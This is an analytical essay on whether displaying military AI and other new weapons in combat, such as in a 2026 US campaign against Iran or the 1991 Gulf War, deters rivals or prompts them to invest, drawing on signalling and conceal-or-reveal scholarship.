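# Showing military AI in combat: does it deter rivals or make them invest?

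## What does it mean to signal a military capability by using it?

On 11 March 2026, in the second week of the American war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper said in a video that AI tools were turning processes that took his forces hours or days into seconds. Cooper heads US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran during Operation* (2026) noted that he identified no particular system. He also did not say whom he was addressing. Iran's commanders could watch the video, and so could Chinese staff officers, American voters and foreign governments looking to buy software.

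Governments have long displayed weapons in parades, tests and wars to impress or frighten others. Political scientists treat such displays as communication and ask when the other side has reason to believe them. The question now applies to military AI because armed forces use targeting software and large numbers of cheap drones in wars that outsiders can follow almost live. A capability signal is an act or disclosure meant to change a rival's estimate of what a state's forces can do. A combat demonstration is any use of a weapon in war that outsiders can observe, whether or not anyone meant it as a signal. Cooper's video was a disclosure, and the strikes were a combat demonstration that may or may not also have been meant as a signal.

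A rival wants to know both a state's capability and its resolve, or willingness to fight. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book on deterrence, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that military planners traditionally look at an enemy's capabilities, whereas deterrence is about intentions. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but Schelling had heard Frenchmen doubt that the same army would defend France. Beijing may therefore learn a good deal about American strike planning from a display of AI-assisted bombing in Iran, but little about whether Washington would fight for Taiwan.

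### Why claims of strength are cheap

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the standard account of why such claims fail to persuade. Two states must divide $100, and a war would cost each $20. A state that expects to win with probability *p* values war at 100*p* − 20 dollars and will refuse any smaller share. If both sides are certain of victory, each holds out for $80, so no division satisfies both. More generally, if the second state puts its own chance of winning at *r*, a peaceful split exists only if (100*p* − 20) + (100*r* − 20) is at most 100, or equivalently if *p* + *r* is at most 1.4. When the two estimates agree, *p* + *r* equals 1 and the states have $40 of room for a bargain, but that room shrinks if both are overconfident.

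When a rival believes a signal of capability, *r* falls. This makes a bargain easier to find, but it also makes the rival settle for less, so every state, weak or strong, gains from being thought strong. Fearon models a case in which the second state can announce anything without penalty before the first decides how much to demand. If the first state demanded less after a fierce announcement, the second would make one whether it was weak or strong, and the first would learn nothing from it. In the model, the demand is therefore the same whatever the announcement (leaving aside cases where the first state picks its demands at random), and so is the risk of war.

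In July 1914, for example, Berlin discounted a sincere warning from Russia. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that his government would not accept threats or military action against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A costly signal avoids this problem. In Fearon's formulation, its cost must be such that a state with less resolve or capability might not wish to send it. He lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in a foreign country, and creating domestic political costs that a leader will bear if the threat proves empty. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon later sorted such measures into two kinds. Leaders sink costs when they incur them up front, as with a mobilisation,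 and they tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they back down. Miscalculation remains possible with both kinds. The most informative acts tend to carry a real risk of war, since only a determined state will accept that risk.

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, made a related distinction in 1970, and Snyder's profile *Robert Jervis* (2000) treats it as the origin of the modern vocabulary. Jervis separated signals, which an actor can send with little effort, from indices, which are too hard to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. A minister's speech about missile accuracy is a signal, while a crater in the right place is an index. Later writers used "signal" for both, hence the term "costly signal", but the older distinction is still useful for AI. Cooper's sentence about seconds instead of hours is a signal, since it took no effort to say. *AI at war in Iran*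 (Harding, 2026) reported 5,500 strikes in 11 days, which a weak air force could not have carried out. That total is an index of American strike capability as a whole, though, and doesn't show how much software contributed.

### What is odd about combat as a signal

Fearon argued that war can become the credible way for states to reveal their strength, because they have good reason to lie about it. A rising state may seek a war to show that others underrate it, and a declining state may do so to show that it is still stronger than most believe. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance, provided it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate by announcing how good its army was, because Russian leaders had no reason to believe it.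 Explaining the war plan would have been more convincing but would also have spoiled the plan, and showing a weapon early usually has the same drawback.

Combat sinks costs, because the state spends munitions and lives, and it ties hands, because leaders stake their reputations on the result. As a signal of capability, though, the expense matters less than the risk of exposing weaknesses. On a test range, the state chooses the weather, the target and the footage to release, while in war the enemy chooses some of these, shoots back and may publicize any failures.

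For the same reason, the state using the weapon loses control of the message. It cannot stop bystanders from filming a miss, and it has even less control over how a foreign general staff interprets a hit. According to Snyder, the central message of Jervis's work on perception is that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see, and that these expectations often come from stereotyped lessons of history. An analyst who already thinks software decides modern wars may find confirmation in a fast air campaign, while a sceptic watching the same campaign may credit the aircraft, the munitions and an outmatched opponent.

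Cheap, uncrewed weapons may also be poor signals of resolve. On a simple reading, a signal is believable when sending it requires sacrifice, so a state that fights with drones proves little about its determination because it risks little. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain made that case in her 2016 book, *Cheap Threats*. She noted that American threats meant to change an opponent's behaviour succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards, once the United States could use force with less sacrifice. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, found the evidence thin. The comparison rests on 19 cases, and reclassifying three doubtful Cold War successes lowers the earlier rate to 27%. Sechser also asked why an adversary would doubt that a state will use force if doing so requires so little sacrifice. He thinks low-risk methods clearly signal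 that the state is sensitive to casualties and may not care enough to stay in the fight.

In *Cheap fights, credible threats*, Amy Zegart reports that her survey of 259 foreign military officers found costly signals less credible than theorists had assumed. She argues that drones demonstrate resolve because a state can keep using them for years. In long wars, as the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* quotes her, the test of resolve becomes "more about sustaining than initiating action". Part of her argument concerns cases where only the coercing state has armed drones, which is no longer true of the United States and China or of Russia and Ukraine. Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto are more pessimistic about drones in counterterrorism. They argue, in an abstract reproduced in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International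 Politics* (2021), that drones do heavy damage to terrorists but make threats and promises of restraint harder to communicate. Together, these studies suggest that drone warfare is decent evidence that a state can keep fighting but poor evidence that it would accept heavy losses.

### The software and the drones

"Military AI" covers many applications rather than a single weapon. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, adopts the political scientist Michael Horowitz's comparison that AI is more like electricity, which other equipment runs on, than like nuclear weapons. The uses she lists include intelligence analysis, decision support, weapons such as drones, and cyber operations. Some of these are much easier for an outsider to see than others.

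An AI targeting system is software that sifts intelligence data to propose, locate or rank targets for human commanders. Satellites, drones and listening posts produce far more images and intercepted signals than analysts can go through. A program trained on labelled examples marks objects that resemble, say, a missile launcher. Other software can compare the marks with further evidence about the same place, discard duplicates and rank the rest by importance. A commander then accepts or rejects a proposed target, and the staff assign a weapon to it. The American example with the longest history is Project Maven, which the Pentagon first used to help find Islamic State fighters (Davis, *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, 2019). Davis also pointed out that misleading data, camouflage and decoys easily fool such image-recognition software. The enemy doesn't see the list of targets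 the software produces, only the strike that follows.

Terminal guidance steers a weapon during the last stretch of its flight. Missiles have had it for decades, but doing it with image-recognition software on a cheap drone is newer. The operator picks out a vehicle through the camera, the onboard program locks on to its shape, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way. This is meant to defeat jamming, which cuts the radio link between drone and operator and is most disruptive near the target. The operator chooses the target and begins the attack, which the program then finishes.

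A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that destroys itself on its target. Larger types fly hundreds of kilometres to coordinates entered before launch and may need no AI. The American LUCAS, first used in combat in the Iran campaign, is one of these drones. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is much smaller and often carries explosives. Its pilot flies it using a live video feed.

In the strict sense, a drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another by software, though press reports use the word for almost any large group. If a quarter of a swarm is shot down, the remaining drones redistribute the targets among themselves. In a mass, which is just many drones launched together, each drone follows its own route, so losing a quarter of them leaves a quarter of the targets unattacked. Davis wrote in 2019 that AI might "eventually" let mixed formations of drones adjust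 instantly to an enemy's manoeuvres. A swarm and a mass can be hard to tell apart from the ground, because fifty drones that arrive from several directions in the same minute may be coordinating or may be following routes timed in advance. Cooper's statement that Iran had launched more than 2,000 drones early in the war was evidence about Iranian stocks and production, but not about whether the drones coordinated.

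### How the news reaches a rival

Combat use reaches a rival government by four routes, and each distorts in its own way.

Official disclosure is the route the sender controls. A military command can announce that a weapon exists, praise it and leave out whatever would help an enemy. This route is also the closest to cheap talk, because the people making the claim gain if others believe it.

Leaks and journalism supply some of the details the government leaves out, sometimes against its wishes. Cooper named no software, but DefenseScoop noted reports that his forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System and Anthropic's Claude. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) had reported Central Command's use of AI tools six days before his video. A rival may trust a leak more than a press release because the leak seems unintended, and a government that understands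 this can leak on purpose.

The enemy and its partners are the ones who can observe a capability's use directly. They can recover wreckage, record radio emissions, time how quickly a launcher is destroyed after it appears, and pass all of this to a friendly government. Direct observation can be the richest source of information about a drone, since engineers can take a captured one apart. But when targeting software runs on a server far from the front, observers can only draw inferences from the tempo and accuracy of attacks. Lonergan argues more generally that AI is especially hard to signal by brandishing it, because it is opaque and there is an incentive to keep it secret.

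The last route is sellers' marketing. A firm whose product has been used in a war can show potential customers footage of it working, and foreign intelligence services can see the same footage at trade fairs. This material may contain a lot of technical detail, but the seller chose the clips and has a strong incentive to credit its own product with a success that had several causes.

The audiences include the enemy under attack, rivals who watch without fighting, allies who want to know what their protector can do, voters at home, and buyers. One statement may serve several of them. Cooper's phrase about making decisions "faster than the enemy can react" suits a foreign adversary. His assurance that humans would always decide what to shoot suits the home public better. He gave it while calls were growing for an independent investigation into the bombing of an Iranian school that killed more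 than 170 people, according to GhanaWeb's *US military confirms use of advanced AI tools in war against Iran*. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, describes US leaders repeatedly giving troops and the public the same assurance. A Chinese planner who read it would instead conclude that a human decision is still required and still takes time. Central Command (CENTCOM) routinely addresses foreigners through pages of public releases in Arabic, Russian, Hebrew, Farsi and Urdu, but that does not prove that any one statement was a message to a rival.

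### Two claims to test

The first claim is that demonstrations deter. A rival sees the weapon work, lowers its estimate of its own chances, and refrains from something it might otherwise have tried. Davis argues that this should matter for AI in particular, because a hugely complex system that nobody has tried in war lacks credibility, and doubts about it could invite a challenge. Combat use would remove some of the doubt. The rivals deterred would mostly be onlookers, because on the usual Western definition, deterrence has already failed against a state that is being bombed. Lonergan cites work by Dima Adamsky showing that Russian thinking instead treats deterrence as something that continues through a war. Lonergan also lists what a deterrent threat needs besides credibility, including reassurance that a state that complies will not suffer anyway. A successful air campaign does not provide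 that reassurance by itself.

The second claim is that demonstrations make rivals invest. The mechanism is the security dilemma, which Jervis defined as a situation where one state's efforts to make itself safer leave others less safe, so they respond in kind. They can respond with a countermeasure, which is a defence or tactic that reduces the effect of a known weapon, or with emulation, which is copying the weapon, organisation or doctrine. Davis expects any state that fears for its most important forces to harden and camouflage them. Even a rival that thinks well of the current US government has a motive to arm. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a "type shift problem", in which a believable signal of good intentions today may be weak evidence of future intentions, because leaders change and the same leaders' aims can change as their power grows. The paper is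 about AI far more powerful than any targeting system, but the problem also applies, to a lesser degree, to ordinary weapons.

A demonstration can both deter a rival and make it invest. A government may postpone a war because of what it saw, and raise its defence budget so that it will be harder to deter next time. The two effects require different evidence. Showing that deterrence worked requires some sign that the rival was considering an attack it never made. Investment can be traced through budgets, contracts and training manuals, which are easier to find but easy to misread, because armed forces plan purchases years ahead. For example, an order for drone defences signed a month after a famous strike may have been planned before the war began.

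## When does a state gain by showing a weapon, and when by hiding it?

Some weapons and techniques lose much of their value once the adversary knows of them. In *Conceal or Reveal*, the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long (2019) call these clandestine capabilities. For example, a technique for disabling enemy missiles before launch may stop working once the enemy learns about it, because engineers can then find and repair the flaw it exploits, whereas a new tank would still work.

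When a state has a weapon that rivals could counter once they understood it, both hiding it and showing it carry risks. If the state keeps the weapon secret, rivals leave it out of their estimates and overrate their chances, which in Fearon's model makes a peaceful bargain harder to find. If it announces the weapon without proof, rivals have good reason to suspect a bluff. If it proves the claim, it helps them find a countermeasure. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) quotes Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, on the Pentagon's policy: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." Work's statement doesn't settle which weapons to reveal and which to conceal.

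Green and Long think a state sometimes gains by revealing a secret capability, whereas scholars had mostly assumed that states would always hide them. The choice depends on how many substitutes the state has and how long the rival would need to counter the capability. It is safe to show if it is one of several and the rival can respond only slowly, but should stay secret if it has no substitute and the rival could neutralise it quickly. Mixed cases are harder. If a capability is irreplaceable but would take a decade to counter, for example, a government has to weigh ten years of political benefit against the eventual loss.

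Two episodes from the early 1980s illustrate the extremes of hiding and revealing a capability. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. Washington kept it secret from the Soviets, who could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying. This showed the Soviets that the Americans could listen in, but the intercept method was hardly unique. New procedures and encryption would also have been expensive, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist a major overhaul.

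### The submarine case

Green and Long's main evidence is the American hunt for Soviet ballistic-missile submarines. In the 1960s the US Navy could track these boats, which gave Washington a warning of Soviet preparations for major war that few other sources could match. American officials believed the Soviets could fix the problem fairly easily if they learned of it, so they guarded the secret closely. John Walker's spy ring inside the Navy revealed it to Moscow. Long recounts in the podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (International Security, 2021) that the Soviets then built much longer-range missiles and moved their submarines close to home, where their own forces could protect them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that better missiles let the Soviets act on a long-standing preference for defence, so the leak may not have been the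 only cause.

Walker's leak was about as believable as a disclosure can be, because the US Navy had tried to prevent it, and the Soviets responded by investing.

By the 1980s the Navy had regained some of its ability to find Soviet submarines. This time American officials were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet boats, however much they knew. Navy leaders therefore spoke about the capability in public, including to Congress. One former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a "mountain" of American military and industrial capability too high to climb. Long judges the policy "fairly effective". The policymaker's remark is good evidence of Washington's intent, but it can't establish what Moscow concluded.

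Timing also matters. Long argues that in a war, particularly one that threatens its survival, a state will simply use what it has. In a crisis, it can reveal a capability to make the rival back down, but the rival may then fix the weakness and return to the dispute in two years. Long therefore thinks revealing is most valuable during peacetime competition, when a state has time to turn the rival's caution into a lasting political gain.

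This reasoning fits poorly with wars against weaker opponents. The United States could bomb Iran without using every secret capability it had, and China and Russia were watching. Using a secret capability in such a war gives a state a modest advantage over the weaker opponent but makes the capability less valuable against a stronger rival. In 1986 the US Air Force nearly sent its secret F-117 stealth aircraft to bomb Libya. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was reluctant to reveal that the aircraft existed, and it was not used.

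### Copying, and hiding the mechanism

A state can also lose by showing a weapon if others copy it. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised this risk of technological diffusion in *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange in which Green and Long replied to them. The risk complicates the advice to show what a rival cannot easily counter, because rivals will badly want such a weapon for themselves. This was less of a problem in the submarine case, because the American advantage rested on an industrial base that the Soviets could not reproduce from a description. That kept them from either countering or copying it. An algorithm, however, may be easy to copy even if it is hard to counter.

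Sometimes a state can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long describe an apparent success with stealth, the techniques that make an aircraft hard to detect, especially by radar. French intelligence had obtained a dossier that revealed most of what the KGB was collecting on Western technology. American officials allegedly used this knowledge to feed Soviet spies misleading details. The Soviets learned that stealth was real and growing, but in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence that they had built a system to defeat it. Green and Long say only that this may have strengthened deterrence.

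The United States also used leaks to show the Soviets their own weaknesses without revealing its methods. The Carter administration leaked Presidential Directive 59 to the *New York Times* so that Moscow would know American missile planners were targeting the Soviet political leadership. Green and Long discuss this leak in a book chapter summarised in *Assessing the Applicability of Natural Language Processing to Traditional Social Science Methodology* (2025).

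Holmes thinks states should generally show what a weapon can do while keeping its technical details secret. A navy, for example, can convince others that it can hit ships at a certain range without publishing data on the missile, its sensors or its fire control. Holmes also warns that total secrecy does military harm, because crews who never practise with a weapon in realistic conditions will use it badly.

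The mitrailleuse, a French machine gun of the 1860s, is a standard example of a hidden weapon, though accounts of it differ. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, writes that France developed it in the utmost secrecy, had little chance to learn how to use it, and got minimal benefit from it in the war of 1870. Brodie had disputed part of this account in *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons* (1953), on the grounds that the design was Belgian and that staff officers from several armies, including Prussia's, had inspected it. He surmised that France was really hiding its plan to use the gun in large numbers.

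### Showing a weapon to make a rival spend

So far, the rival's countermeasure has been a drawback of disclosure. For Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington defence research institute, it can be the purpose. He uses "selective disclosure" to mean revealing a capability in order to provoke a reaction, preferably one that costs the rival a lot and achieves little. Before doing so, a government should ask how much the rival cares about the capability and how the rival's bureaucracy will react. It should also estimate how quickly and at what expense the rival could counter the capability, and how soon the government itself could take the next step.

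Mahnken cites the B-1 bomber, which the United States developed openly, as a programme that served to keep the Soviet Union spending on air defence. Even after intercontinental missiles arrived, the Soviet Union spent about 15% of its military budget on air defence, roughly as much as on its navy. The B-1 was designed to fly under Soviet radar, and American strategists expected it to keep that money going to radars and interceptors rather than to weapons that threatened the United States. In 1987 Weinberger estimated that the Soviets had already invested the equivalent of more than $120 billion in strategic air defence because of American bombers.

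Weinberger gave that figure in an annual report to Congress, where it helped to justify the bomber programme. The Soviets had also favoured air defence long before the B-1, spending more on it than on nuclear weapons between 1945 and the early 1960s. The B-1 may have reinforced that preference without creating much new spending, and it is unknown how much of the $120 billion Moscow would have spent anyway.

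The Air Force, by contrast, declared the F-117 operational in October 1983 but hid it until November 1988. Mahnken reports that after its deployment the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8% a year. If the increases began soon after 1983, the unveiling cannot have caused them, because the aircraft was still secret. The Soviets did know in general terms that stealth was coming. The trade magazine *Aviation Week* had reported on the research in June 1975, and Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, had announced the technology in August 1980.

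Brown's announcement of the stealth programme came in an election season and shocked the programme's managers. It was meant partly to deflect criticism of Carter's decision to cancel an earlier version of the B-1, but the programme would also soon need budgets too large to conceal. The Reagan administration, which had accused Carter of playing politics with stealth, waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117. A Soviet analyst who read either date as a message to Moscow would have missed its domestic political purpose.

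For the larger B-2 stealth bomber, the Air Force ranked security above performance, schedule and cost. Secrecy added perhaps 10–15% to the price. Even so, the FBI discovered in 1981 that an engineer had sold the Soviets information about the bomber's radar, and in 1986 the Air Force published the programme's cost because members of Congress suspected it of using secrecy to avoid scrutiny.

Combat eventually compromised the F-117. The United States used the aircraft sparingly in Panama in 1989 and extensively in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1999, on the fourth night of NATO's air war over Kosovo, Serbian missiles shot one down. Mahnken attributes the loss to luck, low-technology tactics, Serbian adaptation and poor planning by overconfident American forces. Serbia put some of the wreckage in a museum and reportedly gave other pieces to Russia, whose scientists are said to have used them to improve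 air defences against stealth aircraft.

Mahnken, citing Evan Montgomery's *Signals of Strength* (2020), sorts capability demonstrations by purpose. A state may show a new ability that it intends to use, as when an American B-52 bomber sank an amphibious ship in a trial. It may show a "dead end" to tempt a rival into useless work, or display a fading capability to get a last benefit from it, which Mahnken calls a "divestiture". His example of a dead end is the XB-70, an American high-altitude bomber that never entered service. The Soviets built the expensive MiG-25 interceptor and SA-5 missile in response to it and similar aircraft, but neither was well suited to stopping the low-flying bombers that the United States fielded instead. Mahnken doesn't say that Washington planned this, so the case shows that a rival can waste money on a dead end, but not that a government can cause this deliberately.

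The Homing Overlay Experiment was a deception aimed at the Soviet Union. In four tests between February 1983 and June 1984, the United States tried to destroy a missile warhead in flight by hitting it with an interceptor. The organisers planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close enough, so that a near miss would look like a hit, but the first three interceptors were too far off even for that. For the fourth test they removed the explosive and illuminated the target so that the interceptor's infrared sensors could find it more easily. The interceptor hit, and officials announced a success. The deception was originally meant to keep accurate information from the Soviets, and later to make them spend money on missile defences and on ways to defeat American ones.

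The Pentagon then ended the deception. The misses had made it hard to portray the system as reliable, and discovery would have damaged the reputation for superior technology that made the bluff plausible. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled that Soviet leaders treated Reagan's statement about American missile defence as "a real threat". He was describing their reaction to the president's announcement, and it is unclear from his account whether the rigged test added to their alarm.

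Deterrence and cost imposition also require a rival to draw different conclusions. The naval officers hoped Moscow would decide that it couldn't compete and stop trying. A planner who wants a rival to waste money on air defence needs it to believe that a few more years of spending will solve the problem. The same display could have either effect, so a government hoping for restraint may instead face a well-funded countermeasure.

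### Revealing in a crisis

Green and Long doubt the value of revealing secrets in a crisis. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues are more optimistic in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Their formal model has two states, an aggressor and a defender, and each knows its own strength better than the other's. From it they derive three situations in which revealing a secret capability is rational.

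In the first, which they call "reveal to substitute", one state is much stronger than its rival realises. It reveals a new weapon instead of making a more direct show of force, and the rival revises its estimate and backs down. This works only if the gap is large and the rival's intelligence service notices the display and interprets it correctly. In a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, the United States should use this approach only if it is confident of having the military advantage, alone or with allies.

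"Reveal to reduce risk" applies when the two sides are about equal and one is gambling. It draws on prospect theory, the psychological theory that people who think they are losing accept risks they would otherwise refuse. A Chinese leader facing economic decline or factional trouble might blockade Taiwan for that reason. Revealing a hidden weapon would remind the leader how badly the gamble could end and buy time to negotiate.

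A state "reveals to compensate" when it shows a new weapon because its forces have done badly in another war. Russia's performance in Ukraine lowered Western estimates of its army, so Jensen and colleagues expect Moscow to display new weapons more often than Washington in the coming years. The logic also applies to states watching a rival fight. If Beijing judges American forces by their trouble with drones in the Middle East, it will think less of them and have little reason to reveal anything. But if it judges them by how easily they shot down Houthi missiles, it may feel pressure to show something new to keep Washington out of a crisis. A successful American combat demonstration could therefore prompt China to display a weapon of its own, in addition to any deterrence or investment.

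The report gives these results without the equations, so readers cannot check how much each one depends on the assumptions. The second scenario seems to me the weakest guide to action, because a better estimate of the military balance may not sway a leader who is gambling for domestic reasons.

Mahnken likewise thinks that unveiling a weapon in a crisis is unlikely to override the political pressures behind the conflict.

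### How much time a demonstration buys

Suppose a state could attack to win a prize worth 100. It would lose 30 by fighting, whether or not it won, and peace is worth 20 to it. If it believes it would win with probability *p*, attacking is worth 100*p* − 30, so it attacks whenever *p* is above 0.5. The defender reveals a hidden weapon, and the attacker later develops a countermeasure.

| Stage | Attacker's estimate of *p* | Value of attacking | Value of peace | Decision |
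|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demonstration | 0.60 | 30 | 20 | Attack |
| After the demonstration | 0.40 | 10 | 20 | Hold back |
| After countermeasures | 0.55 | 25 | 20 | Attack |

The demonstration deters the attack only until the countermeasure lifts the attacker's estimate back above 0.5, even if the estimate stays below its original level. If it rises steadily from 0.40 to 0.55 over three years, deterrence lapses after two.

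The delay also lowers the defender's chance of winning the eventual war. Suppose the attacker's true chance of winning was 0.40 while the weapon was secret and is 0.55 once the attacker has the countermeasure. If the defender had hidden the weapon, the attacker would have gone to war by mistake, and the defender's chance of winning would have been 0.60. By showing it, the defender gets two years of peace, but its chance of winning after that is only 0.45.

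Two years can be enough if the defender uses them well. A settlement that raised the value of peace to the attacker from 20 to above 25 would keep deterrence in place even after the countermeasure, which is what Long means by locking in a political gain. The defender could also field something new that pushes the estimate back below 0.5. Making the countermeasure expensive deters the attacker only if the expense leaves it with fewer forces or less to spend on them, because it has already spent the money by the time it decides on war.

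### When the weapon is software

Long writes that a rival can sometimes fix a software flaw with a few lines of code, while fixing a physical flaw requires "bending metal". After Walker's leak, the Soviets had to rethink their whole ballistic-missile submarine design. If a countermeasure takes twelve weeks instead of three years, the attacker in the example is deterred for eight weeks.

An AI targeting system, however, does not usually depend on a single flaw. Its owner can reveal that it finds and ranks targets quickly without making it useless, because a rival that wants to escape fast targeting must disperse its forces, move them more often or put them underground, which takes time and money. Revealing the details is riskier, since a rival that learns which shapes or heat patterns the software relies on can design decoys and camouflage to fool it. By Green and Long's tests, a state should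 advertise the speed and hide the details, as Admiral Cooper did in his video.

The owner can update software quickly too, so the outcome depends on which side adapts faster. If the owner can answer each countermeasure within the eight weeks, deterrence may hold. But the rival has to know, or at least suspect, that the update exists, and an update that no outsider has seen is private information again. Mahnken suggests that a state with a record of hiding capabilities and later revealing them may gain a reputation for having more in reserve, which would partly solve this problem.

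Rivals can also learn from weapons they recover. An American D-21B reconnaissance drone came down on Soviet territory in 1969, and Moscow reportedly learned from it. The Russian press reported in 2018 that Russia had obtained two Tomahawk cruise missiles used in Syria and planned to study them for electronic warfare. Armed forces now lose cheap drones in far larger numbers. If a drone carries its recognition program on board, an enemy who recovers it may get a copy, unless the maker has encrypted the program or set it to erase itself. Running the targeting software on a distant server avoids this risk.

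Rivals can also learn from published work. In the podcast, Ernest Herold, a former NATO official who had also worked at IBM, said the technology industry is used to open standards and not inclined to secrecy. According to Brodie's history, technical journals printed detailed drawings of new naval guns and engines for most of the nineteenth century, and governments rarely objected. Krupp introduced a new armour plate in 1895, and within three years all the world's navies were putting it on new ships. Admiral Tirpitz opposed buying submarines for Germany partly because richer countries could pay for the experiments.

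But access to a design did not guarantee that an army would use it. Prussia had adopted a breech-loading rifle, the needle-gun, by 1851 and used it in 1864 while fighting alongside Austria. The Austrians had the chance to see its advantages but did not adopt it, and in 1866 the Prussians beat them with it. Similarly, a rival that reads a paper on image recognition still needs suitable data and officers willing to change how they work.

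A government deciding what to show therefore needs to know how quickly a particular rival will respond. In 1985 American intelligence estimated that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least a decade. It could make such forecasts partly because Adolf Tolkachev, a leading designer at a Soviet radar bureau, had been spying for the United States since 1977. Mahnken thinks the United States understands China and Russia less well than it understood the Soviet Union late in the Cold War.

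## How did rivals respond to the 1991 Gulf War and to later displays of new weapons?

The 1991 Gulf War is probably the best-documented modern case of governments watching new American weapons in combat and then changing their own forces. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, a US-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for 43 days from 17 January 1991. The main ground campaign lasted only the final 100 hours. China, which did not take part in the war, adopted a new military strategy within two years.

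### What the coalition showed

F-117 stealth aircraft bombed Baghdad at night, and Iraqi gunners never hit one. They dropped laser-guided bombs, which steer towards a spot of laser light that an aircraft shines on the target. Military briefers showed journalists recordings of such bombs flying into buildings. Ground troops used GPS, the American satellite navigation system, to cross a desert with few landmarks. Radar aircraft tracked planes and vehicles from a safe distance and passed the results to commanders, who directed the air forces of several countries under one daily plan.

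The recordings gave a misleading idea of the typical bomb. Guided weapons made up 8% of the tonnage dropped and 84% of the cost of munitions, according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), a summary by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. The much fuller version, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), compares what the Pentagon and manufacturers had said about particular weapons with strike records and damage reports from the war.

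The Pentagon had told Congress that 80% of the bombs dropped by F-117s hit their targets. GAO estimated that a planned F-117 strike had a 41% to 60% chance of hitting its target. The figures differ partly because the Pentagon counted only bombs dropped, while GAO counted all planned strikes. The F-117s released bombs on only about three-quarters of scheduled missions, so an 80% hit rate per bomb dropped means 60% per planned strike. GAO also found that about a third of the reported hits lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other records. Excluding those hits lowers the rate to about 40%.

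Other claims were less accurate. Texas Instruments advertised its guidance system as "one target, one bomb", but every target in GAO's sample had received at least two bombs, and the average was four. The Pentagon's 98% success rate for the Tomahawk cruise missile counted only successful launches, not hits. Lockheed wrote that F-117s had struck 37 important targets on the first night and caused Iraq's air defences to collapse. Pilots had reported hits on 21 of the 37, and only two of the 11 air-defence targets with damage reports were completely destroyed.

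Defenders of the weapons objected to the analysis. The Spokesman-Review reported that Frederick Frostic, a Pentagon official, called it simplistic because the more complex weapons had faced the toughest defences. In *GAO Launches a Dud*, an *Air Force Magazine* editorial, Correll found it hard to imagine worse military advice. GAO had called the F-117's hit rate highly effective and wrote that the performance of some advanced systems may have been unprecedented. Its data could not settle the argument because several types of aircraft often bombed the same target before anyone assessed the damage.

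A foreign analyst could also have found weaknesses in the campaign. The coalition had almost six months to prepare, the terrain suited bombing, and Iraq barely used electronic countermeasures. Even with these advantages, the hunt for mobile Scud missile launchers produced no confirmed kills. A CIA analysis found that more than 70% of the tanks in three divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, were intact when the ground attack began.

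Impressing outsiders was at most a secondary aim of the war. The air campaign's listed objectives all concerned Iraq. MERIP's *New Enemies for a New World Order* (1992) argued that the Bush administration saw the war as, among other things, a conflict that could define American strategy for the 1990s, as Korea had done for the Cold War. That claim concerns America's role in the world and doesn't show that anyone chose weapons to impress Moscow or Beijing. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, approved no more Tomahawk strikes after 1 February, although officials who wanted to impress rivals would have had good reason to continue them. According to GAO, the strikes ended either because Washington disliked the television coverage of daylight strikes in Baghdad or because the missiles cost too much for their small warheads.

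Much of the deliberate display came after the war, in the Pentagon's report to Congress and in company advertising. Its main audience was the people who paid for weapons. In a 1993 review of its forces, the Pentagon cited the performance of stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs in the Gulf to support its recommendations on what to buy.

### How China turned the war into doctrine

China's armed forces, the PLA, had begun planning for smaller wars before 1991. In December 1988 the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA, adopted a strategy for "local wars" on China's periphery. The strategy did not describe how the PLA would fight such a war or what forces it would need. Fravel (2018), in *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity*, argues that the PLA learned both from the Gulf War. MIT's *The (evolving) art of war* gives the same account, drawn from his book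 *Active Defense*.

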